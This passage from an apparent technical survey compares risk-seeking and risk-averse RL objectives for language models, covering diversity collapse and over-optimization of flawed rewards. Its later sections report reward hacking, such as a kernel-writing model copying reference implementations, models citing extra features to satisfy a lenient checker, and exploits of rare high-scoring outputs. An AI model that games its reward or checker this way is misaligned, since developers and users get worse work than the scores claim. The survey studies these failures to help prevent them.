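Success can fall on some prompts because they share strategies with others. Suppose a model has two strategies and cannot tell from a prompt which one will work. Strategy A always works on 70% of the prompts and never on the rest, while strategy B always works on the other 30%. The reference policy uses each half the time. The table shows the best mix under several objectives without a KL penalty.

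| Objective | Use of strategy A | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 50% | 50% | 99.6% |
| Success rate | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Entropic, η = −2 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Entropic, η = 2 | 76% | 61% | 97% |
| log p | 70% | 58% | 98% |
| Pass@8 | 53% | 51% | 99.6% |

Ordinary training abandons strategy B, and although this doesn't lower the success rate on the first attempt, it makes 30% of the prompts unsolvable. Training with an objective that is concave in the success rate keeps both strategies, because raising a prompt's success rate adds less to the objective when that rate is already high. In this sense, risk seeking over samples preserves diversity, unlike risk aversion over samples.

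*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that if each strategy is the only one that works on some prompts, every change in the mix of strategies that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one prompt. If the success rate also falls on the hardest prompts, the untrained model is certain to have the higher pass@k at large k, because those prompts dominate pass@k when k is large. The first result can fail if each strategy is merely the best one on some prompt. In Liu's counterexample, moving all the probability from two specialized strategies to one that does nearly as well everywhere raises average success by 17 points without lowering the success rate on any prompt.

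Liu also concludes that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model can solve, but this conclusion is built into the mathematical setup, which fixes how well each strategy works on each prompt and lets training change only how often the model uses each one. The curriculum results, and MaxRL's gains in both pass@1 and pass@k, show that real training can do more than this.

Random sampling can also reduce output diversity. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the decline to prompts that the untrained model rarely solves. On these prompts, the model can converge on a wrong approach during training before it samples a correct response.

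Both accounts suggest that training should focus more on hard prompts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tested this by grouping prompts according to how many of eight responses were correct, then restricting updates to one group at a time. Updates on prompts with no correct responses raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on both benchmarks, while updates on easier prompts could lower it.

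### A risk-averse method that reports more diversity

Experimental results seem to conflict on whether risk seeking or risk aversion helps diversity. Jiang and colleagues found that their risk-seeking method, RS-GRPO, produced more distinct answers than GRPO. Ren and colleagues report that risk-averse training prevents the collapse of entropy, the randomness of the policy's output, and that risk-seeking training speeds up the collapse.

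An earlier study supports the second view. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to reach goals while avoiding obstacles, and gave extra weight to either the worst or the best episodes. They expected extra weight on bad episodes to keep the policy more random, because such updates mainly push probability away from actions that went badly. Extra weight on good episodes concentrates probability on actions that already work. In the experiments, the version that gave bad episodes extra weight did have higher entropy. It also earned more reward at lower cost than two standard methods in five of six environments, and a milder version did so in the sixth.

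We can reconcile this study with RS-GRPO because the study's pessimistic method and RS-GRPO's optimistic one both direct training towards hard cases. Markowitz and colleagues placed the goal and obstacles at random in each episode and ranked all the episodes together, so the worst ones probably came disproportionately from difficult layouts. RS-GRPO compares responses to the same prompt and favors the best of them, which gives more weight to prompts where success is rare.

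The same explanation might seem to cover RiskPO, the method of Ren and colleagues. It scores questions in bundles, here of five, by the number of correct answers. The model answers each question ten times, which makes ten bundles with one answer per question. The objective is

1.5 × (contribution of the lowest 20% of bundle scores) + (contribution of the next 60%),

where a contribution is the part of the average score that comes from those bundles. The top 20% count for nothing. If a and b are the 20th and 80th percentiles of the scores, every answer in a bundle with score R gets the weight

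−(b − R)₊ − 0.5 (a − R)₊.

Ren and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Their method averaged 46.7% pass@1, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, a GRPO variant. Some of the differences come from very few problems. The 6.7-point lead over DAPO on AIME 2024, for instance, is a difference of two problems out of 30. Ren and colleagues tested the parts of the method on easier problems, using another model of the same size.

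| Training | Average pass@1 on MATH and GSM8K |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.6% |
| RiskPO, bundles of 5 | 68.3% |
| RiskPO, no extra weight on the lowest 20% | 67.2% |
| RiskPO, bundles of 10 | 66.7% |
| RiskPO, no bundles | 65.8% |

A risk-seeking version, which put the extra weight on the top 20% instead, lost entropy quickly and reached 54% accuracy on MATH. The risk-averse version's entropy settled at around 0.2, and it reached 56%.

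### Does RiskPO favor hard questions?

As an earlier section explained, RiskPO cannot favor hard questions when the questions in a bundle are independent draws, because the bundle scores then depend only on the average success rate. We can also see this from the weights. With an average success rate of 50%, a is 2 and b is 3, so bundles with 0, 1 and 2 correct answers get weights of −4, −2.5 and −1, and bundles with more correct answers get 0. A correct answer to any question raises the bundle's score by one, and how much that changes the weight depends only on the other four questions. On average, a correct answer gets 0.84 more weight than an incorrect one, whether the question is hard or easy.

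The expected update is therefore 0.84 times the ordinary success-rate gradient. GRPO weights a question with a 1% success rate five times as heavily as one with a 50% success rate, so RiskPO puts less relative weight on hard questions than GRPO does. In the two-strategy example, RiskPO would train the model to stop using strategy B, just as ordinary training does.

One reported result is hard to reconcile with this. RiskPO and GRPO had almost the same average training reward, yet RiskPO did clearly better on the lower tail. For bundles of independent questions, equal averages imply equal tails. The tail may instead describe success rates on individual questions, or the questions in a bundle may not have been independent.

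The theoretical argument about entropy has a similar weakness. In a small step, entropy falls by about the step size times the covariance between a response's log-probability and its weight. Ren and colleagues prove that this covariance is lower for their objective than for the average reward, under an assumption about how confident the model is in its best and worst answers. But for a single prompt with right-or-wrong rewards, the average weight takes only two values, so the covariance can be lower only because the gap between them is smaller. A lower learning rate would have the same effect.

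Another possible explanation is that RiskPO's weights are never positive, so it never directly reinforces an answer. *AGPO* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhu and colleagues, which found that penalizing wrong answers preserves more of the untrained model's abilities than reinforcing right ones. However, shifting all the weights by a constant affects only the noise and the reuse of samples. The general formula in Ren and colleagues' paper would also make the risk-seeking version's weights non-positive, so their sign alone may not explain why the two versions differed. The higher entropy may be real, but it is weak evidence that risk aversion preserves diversity.

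### Entropy, distinct answers and coverage

Part of the disagreement comes from using "diversity" for three different properties. The first is policy entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is. The second is the number of distinct answers or strategies the model produces. The third is coverage, or average pass@k, which is the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts.

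Entropy, variety of strategies, number of distinct answers and coverage are different measures, and a model can be high on one and low on another. A model that words the same proof in a thousand ways has high entropy but only one strategy. If it gives a different wrong answer each time, it has many distinct answers but no coverage. A model that always gives the same correct answer to each problem has full coverage and zero entropy. Markowitz and colleagues similarly found that one competing method had higher entropy than theirs but lower reward.

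The evidence on RiskPO is mostly about entropy. RiskPO also had higher pass@16 than GRPO on the benchmarks where Ren and colleagues measured it, and they take this as a sign that the model can solve problems that the untrained model can't. But the decline that Yue and colleagues found often appears only at much larger k, and testing for it requires comparing RiskPO with the untrained model, not with GRPO.

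Counting distinct answers requires measuring how different two answers are. A common measure is the average distance between pairs, but this can reward a model for giving only two kinds of answer. If four answers lie on a line from 0 to 1, their average distance is 0.67 with two at each end and only 0.56 when they are evenly spaced. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, instead represent each answer as a vector and use the squared volume that the vectors span, which is zero if any two answers are identical. They tested both measures as training rewards on a request to recommend a city. A model trained only for quality kept naming the same city, the one trained with average distance named mostly two large cities, and the one trained with volume named the widest range.

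### Rewarding diversity directly

Risk-seeking objectives preserve variety only as a side effect of seeking success on more prompts. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reward variety explicitly with a method called DARLING. A classifier predicts which responses to a prompt mean the same thing, and DARLING multiplies each response's quality score by the fraction of the other responses that differ from it in meaning.

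This removes the flat optimum. Suppose all responses are correct, and 90% use one solution while 10% use another. A response with the common solution then gets a reward of about 0.1, and one with the rare solution gets about 0.9, so training moves the two solutions towards equal use. Incorrect responses still get zero reward, even when they are original.

On general instructions, the method gave these results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

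| Training | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Distinct answers per prompt | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| GRPO, no division by standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 | 94.1% |
| Quality × new four-word sequences | 53.8% | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 96.0% |

GRPO cut the number of distinct answers by 60%, but the word-level measure of diversity hardly changed. DARLING restored the variety and had the highest win rate. Not dividing by the standard deviation contributed to both results. With the division, the same diversity reward gave a win rate of 51.6% and only 3.35 distinct answers per prompt.

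On four sets of competition problems, DARLING raised the average pass@128 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 50.2% to 61.0%, while GRPO raised it to 53.4%. Pass@1 was 26.9% with DARLING and 23.4% with GRPO. When the reward measured variety by four-word sequences instead of meaning, the model learned to exploit it by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was, and pass@1 fell to 22.5%.

*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) needs no classifier because it uses rewards with several components, such as the separate tests that a program must pass. The model writes three answers in sequence, so it can see its earlier attempts. The algorithm draws random weights for the components, takes the best of the three answers under each set of weights, and averages the results. With two components, a pair of answers scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) gets 0.75 on average, while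 two answers that both score (0.6, 0.6) get 0.6. The specialized pair scores higher even though each of its answers is worse when the components count equally.

The table shows the average highest reward among 30 responses, using the same fixed weights that GRPO trained on.

| Training | Multi-step reading questions | Mazes | Chains of clues | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
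| GRPO | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Max@k | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Vector Policy Optimization | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.95 |

Max@k training is risk-seeking, and on all four tasks its responses varied more in their reward components than GRPO's did. This is further evidence that risk seeking does not always destroy diversity. Rewarding a range of trade-offs did better still on three tasks and about equally well on tool use. On mazes, though, every trained model remained below the untrained one, so none of these methods fully prevented the decline that Yue and colleagues described.

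More variety was not always better. A version that wrote three answers but used fixed weights had more varied rewards on the reading questions than Vector Policy Optimization, yet its best of 30 responses averaged only 0.63. Vector Policy Optimization also had a lower pass@1 than GRPO on programming problems. It had no advantage in highest reward on a dataset where the same response nearly always scored highest on every component, because there were few trade-offs for the answers to cover.

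## Errors in the upper tail of a learned reward

Risk-seeking training gives most of its weight to the highest rewards. If those rewards come from a reward model or an imperfect checker, some are high only because of scoring errors, so selecting for high scores also selects for these errors.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose someone scores several options, with errors that average zero for each option, and picks the one with the highest score. On average, the chosen option will be worse than its score suggests. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. If a is the option with the highest score and b is the option that is truly best, then

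score(a) − quality(a) ≥ score(a) − quality(b) ≥ score(b) − quality(b).

The first step holds because b is at least as good as a, and the second holds because a scores at least as high as b. The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages at least zero.

When three options are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the highest score overestimates its option's quality by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average overestimate is 1.54. Real differences in quality reduce the effect. For three options spaced one unit apart in quality, the average overestimate is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which corrected the original figure of 0.22.

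A response's score is the sum of its true quality and a scoring error. If these are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1 across a model's sampled responses, scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the highest-scoring of 16 responses scores about 2.5 on average. Because quality and error have equal variance, half of any score is error on average, so this response has a true quality of only about 1.25. The highest-scoring of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and has a quality of about 2.3. Half of the gain from KL-penalized training is also error, with a mean score of 2/τ and a mean quality of 1/τ.

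In this case the scores are too optimistic, but optimizing them still improves quality. This does not hold for all error distributions. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They distinguish a weak form, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies.

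### Heavy-tailed errors and Catastrophic Goodhart

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and normal distributions are not. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy π0, then for any target average reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from π0, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

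The construction makes extreme rewards slightly more common. The table shows it for a reward that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1.

| Rewards above | Probability under π0 | New probability | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

For a normally distributed reward with the same variance, the same rise would take a KL divergence of 150.

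True quality can improve only slightly at such a small divergence. If quality is normally distributed, a policy at KL divergence D can raise mean quality by at most √(2D) standard deviations, which is 0.55 in the first row and 0.02 in the second. More generally, the result requires quality to be light-tailed, but not independent of the error.

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training will produce them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the constant Z in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite for every τ, so the penalized objective has no maximum and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence will both grow large, in which case quality may improve too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because making rare exploits more extreme can then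 raise the reward more than improving ordinary responses does.

They also prove that lowering τ raises average quality without limit if quality and error are independent, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

The independence condition matters. In one of their examples, quality is standard normal, and scoring errors are normal with variance 4 for responses whose quality lies between −1 and 1. Other responses have no scoring error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all very high scores go to mediocre responses. Among responses that score above 5, average quality is about 0.4. As the threshold rises, this average approaches 1 (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0), even though much better responses exist. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) likewise finds that light tails do not rule out harm when error depends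 on quality.

To see whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues tested one based on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences also found no way to raise the average reward much with a small KL divergence. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

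Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Over-optimization, in which true quality falls as the learned reward rises, still occurs with small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error depends on quality.

### How convex transforms create heavy tails

A convex transform can make a light-tailed reward heavy-tailed. For example, exp(r) is heavy-tailed when r is normal, so the theorem applies to exp(r).

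For example, suppose scores under π0 are standard normal. A policy that raises the probability of scores above 7 from about one in 800 billion to 1% has a KL divergence from π0 of only 0.22. It raises the average of exp(r) from 1.6 to about 14, but the average raw score rises by only 0.07.

The entropic objective takes a logarithm after averaging, but rare high scores can still dominate it. At η = 1, its value for π0 is 0.5. Giving scores above 20 a total probability of 1 in 8,000 raises the value to about 11, at a KL divergence of only 0.02 from π0. In practice, sampling limits the danger, because a group of 16 responses will almost never include such a score. If one does appear, RS-GRPO cannot give it a weight above 15/η.

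Max@k is also risk-seeking, but it cannot create heavy tails. The highest of k non-negative rewards is never more than their sum, so max@k is at most k times the average reward. However, it does amplify existing errors. Suppose honest responses have standard normal scores and a rare exploit scores 10. If weights are measured relative to the average honest response, ordinary training gives the exploit 10 times the weight of an honest response that scores 1, and max@8 gives it more than 250 times the weight.

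A transform that is bounded above prevents unlimited reward. For instance, the log-sigmoid never exceeds 0, which is consistent with the earlier finding that it reduced shortcuts. Quantile transforms such as exp(10q) are also bounded above, despite being convex.

The ceiling has to apply to each response's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues instead consider a bounded function of the average reward. A policy that occasionally gets extreme rewards can then nearly reach the ceiling with almost no KL divergence from π0, so near-optimal policies have about the same true quality as π0.

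Errors below the ceiling still affect training. Suppose a response deserves a score of −3 but gets 0, and the reference score is 0. At τ = 1, this error multiplies the response's weight by 20 under the raw reward and by 11 under the log-sigmoid. With either reward, the policy converges to the highest-scoring response as τ goes to 0, even if that score is wrong.

A ceiling can also remove real information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true profits are heavy-tailed. If a developer clips its rewards, the agent has no incentive to distinguish a large gain or loss from an enormous one.

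### A penalty on large probability ratios

Another remedy changes the penalty instead of the reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence of order α:

D_α(π ‖ π0) = (1/(α − 1)) log E under π0 of (π/π0)^α.

Here α is above 1 and is unrelated to the α in CVaR. Raising the probability ratio to a power heavily penalizes turning a very rare response into an uncommon one. The two policies in the table of extreme rewards have divergences of order 2 of 11.5 and 18.4, compared with KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003.

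The optimal policy's weight on a response also changes, from exp(r/τ) to a value proportional to (r − c)^(1/(α − 1)) if the reward r exceeds a threshold c, and to zero otherwise. At α = 2, the weight therefore rises only linearly with the reward above the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a cap on Rényi divergence limits the rise in average learned reward if the probability of a reward beyond x falls at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ), for some positive K and θ. This condition holds for any fixed power of a normally distributed score, but not for the exponential of one. For the Rényi divergence of order 2, D₂, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the average can rise by at most √(exp(D₂) − 1) standard deviations, a simpler limit that also covers the exponential. Neither bound guarantees that true quality improves.

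Best-of-N sampling has a similar safeguard, because it can multiply the probability of any response by at most N, but it can still fail to select good responses. Under slightly stronger conditions, Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the score threshold eventually selects responses that are no better than average.

Zhang and colleagues also ran what appears to be the closest published test of a convex transform on a flawed reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on scores from a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger one. Before training, they raised each score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. The powers above 1 make the transform convex for positive scores and concave for negative ones.

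With a KL penalty and any power above 1, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from π0, while the training reward generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and then leveled off.

Curvature may not explain the whole collapse. The penalty coefficient was 1 in every run, and the eighth power turns a score of 2 into 256, so the transform also changes the size of the reward relative to the penalty. Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so the same coefficient also restrains the policy more. The judge was also a reward model, so it could have its own errors.

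In a second experiment, they trained a model to search for token sequences that a reward model overrates. Under a KL penalty, the untransformed rewards became heavy-tailed. Samples from an ordinary model, like those Kwa and colleagues scored, may therefore miss tails that training can reach. Rényi penalties reduced the extreme scores, and the rating from a separate reward model leveled off instead of falling.

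### False passes and repeated attempts

A checker's rewards have a ceiling of 1, so they cannot have heavy tails, but the checker can still pass wrong answers. On a prompt that the model never solves, a 1% false-pass rate gives a measured pass@64 of

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%.

Risk-seeking objectives give such prompts some of their largest weights. The table compares an unsolvable prompt with a 1% pass rate to an easier prompt with a 10% pass rate.

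| Objective | Weight at 1% pass rate | Weight at 10% pass rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 3.3 | 3 |
| log p | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Pass@64 | 34 | 0.08 | 405 |

The damage depends on which wrong answers pass. If every wrong answer has the same 1% chance of passing, no answer has a higher expected reward than another, so the expected gradient on the prompt is zero and pass@64 weighting only amplifies noise. If the checker always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, the gradient consistently makes that kind more common. This matches Hou's experiments with faulty checkers, where random errors did little harm to training and systematic errors did a lot.

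Pass@64 training also barely reinforces an exploit once it works reasonably often, whereas ordinary training keeps pushing the success rate towards 100%. The main risk from pass@64 is therefore that a model learns to use an exploit occasionally on many prompts it cannot solve.

Normalization can produce a similar effect. In *Kevin* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write GPU kernels often copied the reference implementation instead of writing its own. When a model cannot write a correct kernel, such copies are likely to be the only responses with a positive reward, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation then reinforces them disproportionately. The researchers switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model but still needed stricter checks to stop it from leaving the hardest operations unchanged.

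A pass is weaker evidence of correctness on a hard prompt. If 1% of wrong answers pass, then 8% of passing answers are wrong when the model's true success rate is 10%, 50% when it is 1%, and 91% when it is 0.1%.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Mining or Synthesis?* by asking human experts to re-evaluate mathematics answers that a checker had accepted. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce at least one accepted answer and one rejected answer.

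| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% wrong | 35% wrong | 49% wrong |
| Stricter AI judge | 12% wrong | 18% wrong | 24% wrong |

The AI judge found the same trend but only about half as many errors, so an AI audit could seriously understate the problem.

Rao and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. Choosing the accepted answers from 16 attempts instead of 2 tripled the number of training pairs, from 5,246 to 16,241, but average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 21.7% to 20.7%. They attribute the drop to lucky guesses with faulty reasoning. The larger shift needed to learn rare answers could also contribute. Rao and colleagues prove that this shift grows with the number of attempts, even with a perfect checker.

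### When training increases the share of false passes

KL-penalized training of an unrestricted policy preserves the relative probabilities of passing answers, so false passes don't become more likely relative to correct answers. Sharing parameters across prompts changes this. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) held the false-pass rate fixed and varied how many prompts accepted the same wrong answer. The policy exploited the flaw more as more prompts shared it, at every learning rate for which training converged. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect.

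Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when ordinary training on such a checker increases the share of false passes among accepted answers. One cause is that false passes contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share, so a larger share tends to grow further. The other is that an update favoring correct answers over rejected ones may favor false passes even more. True accuracy falls when the growth in this share outweighs the rise in acceptance. For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the share of false passes rises from 20% to 40%, true accuracy falls from 40% to 36%.

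Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem cannot be detected from the training record alone, because the prompts, responses and verdicts it contains would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. So no method that relies only on this record can guarantee fewer false passes without losing correct answers. This applies to risk-averse and risk-seeking weights too, since they use the same verdicts. Moya and colleagues instead add a correction based on audits that establish whether some accepted answers are correct. In their language-model experiment, accuracy fell while the checker's reward rose, and the correction reversed the fall.

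### Measured over-optimization

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that true reward in best-of-N sampling can rise with more optimization and then fall. It proves that, under regularity conditions, true reward has at most one such turning point, so a developer who can measure it can look for a single best setting. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. A square-root-logarithmic formula fit the results well across model sizes, levels of preference noise and optimization methods. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to prevent the decline by penalizing atypical responses.

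Over-optimization also occurs when an AI grader checks responses against a list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards rose sharply for models trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, but ratings from a stronger panel improved much less and then leveled off. Performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Training with a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, and HealthBench performance was still improving at the end of training.

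*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task where an exact checker could score every response, so it could measure the true reward throughout training. The model had to explain a decision by citing the features that determined it. Starting from a true reward of 0.731, 150 steps of training gave these results:

| Checker used in training | Reward from that checker | True reward |
|---|---|---|
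| Exact | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Flawed, easy to satisfy by citing too much | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Flawed, checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Under the first flawed checker, the model learned to cite extra features. In one case it cited eight when only three mattered, which made the explanation trivially sufficient. The second flawed checker accepted nearly every response almost from the start, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from.

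These experiments used ordinary objectives or best-of-N sampling. No published test appears to train a model for pass@k or max@k against a reward known to be flawed and measure true performance separately. The closest evidence is from Zhang and colleagues' power transforms and Rao and colleagues' comparison of 2 and 16 attempts, but neither isolates the effect of the objective. A direct test could train models with several values of k against the same flawed checker, score every response with an exact checker, and compare the results at equal KL divergence.

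## Variable outputs and uncertain rewards as two kinds of risk

Most of the objectives discussed so far treat a response's score as a fixed number, even when the score may be wrong. A developer who accounts for this possible error has two risks to manage. The policy's responses may vary in quality (aleatory uncertainty), and the developer may not know how good a given response is (epistemic uncertainty).

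Suppose policy P gives two responses equally often, one certainly worth 0 and the other certainly worth 2. Policy Q always gives the same response, which is equally likely, given the evidence, to be worth 0 or 2. Two reward models trained on that evidence give the same scores to P's responses, but one gives Q's response a 0 and the other gives it a 2. The table shows the value of each policy under four rules.

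| Rule | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 |
| Certainty equivalent under √r, over both sources | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CVaR over samples, α = ½, using the models' average score | 0 | 1 |
| Average score minus half the variance between models | 1 | 0.5 |

A concave transform averaged over both sources of risk treats P and Q the same, because it depends only on the overall probability of each reward, which is equal for the two. CVaR fine-tuning penalizes only P, because every sample from Q has the same average score. A penalty on disagreement between reward models affects only Q.

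The difference matters when a policy is used repeatedly. Over 100 independent uses, P's average reward will be close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while Q's will be either 0 or 2. If we apply exponential utility with η = −1 to the total reward from ten uses, the certainty equivalent per use is 0.57 for P but only 0.07 for Q.

More labels can resolve the uncertainty about Q's reward. If another response is certainly worth 1, a developer who learns what Q's response is worth can choose the better of the two, which raises the expected reward from 1 to 1.5. More labels don't help with P, because the rewards for its responses are already known, but training can make P give its better response every time. When the uncertainty comes from people disagreeing about a response, more labels only measure the disagreement more precisely.

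### A lower reward for uncertain responses

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a way to turn doubt into a lower reward. They replace a response's single score with a distribution p over what the response might be worth. An adversary may then shift p towards lower rewards, at a cost of τ per unit of KL divergence. This is the adversary from the dual form of the entropic objective, with η = −1/τ, so the pessimistic reward is

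−τ log E under p of exp(−r/τ).

Here the average is over the possible rewards of one response, not over the policy's responses. The result replaces r in ordinary KL-penalized training. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the pessimistic reward is exactly

μ − σ²/(2τ).

The formula connects three common rules for combining the scores of an ensemble of reward models. It approaches the average score as τ grows and the lowest score as τ goes to 0. When the scores are normally distributed, it equals the average minus λ times the variance between models, with λ = 1/(2τ).

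The normal formula can give values that are far too low when τ is small. For Q's response at τ = 1, it gives 0.5, close to the exact 0.57. At τ = 0.1, it gives −4, while the exact value is 0.07 and neither model scores the response below 0. Hahami and colleagues point out that the formula can fall below every model's score, but still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, which give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models.

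The derivation also uses τ both to limit how far the policy moves from π0 and to limit the adversary. Hahami and colleagues do this for simplicity and say the two coefficients need not be equal. Keeping them separate seems wiser, since developers often set the KL coefficient below 0.1, and using the same value for the adversary would put an ensemble like the one for Q close to the worst-case rule.

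### The optimistic branch

The same paper derives an optimistic reward, τ log E[exp(r/τ)], which equals μ + σ²/(2τ) for a normal distribution. It treats exp(r/τ) as the probability that a response with reward r is "optimal", averages this over p, and applies Bayes' rule with π0 as the prior. At τ = 1, Q's response has an optimistic reward of 1.43.

This bonus comes from exponentiating the reward before averaging, which is also why exponential weights favored lucky outcomes in an earlier section. Uncertainty about the reward does not justify the bonus by itself. A developer who maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty would use only the mean μ, because that objective is linear in the reward.

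Optimism is more reasonable when someone will check the response. A bad guess then wastes only one check, and a good guess reveals a better response. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, lists several that use uncertainty bonuses to guide exploration. Without a check, optimism worsens the optimizer's curse because it favors the scores most likely to be wrong.

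### Separate and combined risks in reinforcement learning

Work on other kinds of agents had already separated the two risks. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that has a probability distribution over possible environments. They compute the agent's expected return R in each environment m and apply exponential utility only to the differences between environments:

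(1/η) log E over m of exp(η E[R | m]).

If we treat the two reward models as two possible environments, this objective at η = −1 gives 1 for P and 0.57 for Q. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis contrast it with averaging u(R) over both environments and chance, and they describe that average as sensitive only to chance. But the square-root row in the table shows that the average also penalizes doubt.

Their experiments give little evidence that caution helps. In a grid world, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically. In an option-pricing task, the agent with η = −0.001 was overly cautious, while those with η = −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like an ordinary agent. This is the reverse of what one would expect.

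Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, deliberately combine the two risks. Their agent learns from a fixed dataset, so it cannot resolve its doubts by trying things out. They train several models of the environment and apply one risk measure to outcomes drawn from all of them. If chance contributes variance σ_A² within each model and the models' predictions differ with variance σ_E², the total variance is

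σ_A² + σ_E².

The agent therefore avoids both actions with highly variable results and actions unlike those in the data, where the models disagree. In the paper's one-step example, an ordinary agent chose an action outside the data. An agent that maximized the average of the worst 10% of outcomes stayed within the data, and it rejected the action with the highest mean there because the results varied too much. Combining the two risks suits one-time decisions, when no labels will arrive in time. It suits a chatbot less well, because a chatbot may repeat the same error for millions of users.

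Composite risk allows a different attitude to each source of risk. *SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) applies one risk measure to the chance outcomes within each environment, then another to the resulting values across environments. With CVaR at α = ½ for chance and a plain average across environments, P is worth 0 and Q is worth 1. Swapping the two measures makes P worth 1 and Q worth 0, and using CVaR for both makes both policies worth 0.

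They prove that an additive combination of the two risks, as they define it, amounts to averaging across environments, so it would not penalize Q. In a simulated highway with ten cars, the agent that used CVaR at both levels crashed less often than agents that used the additive version or the other methods tested.

### Hedging across reward functions

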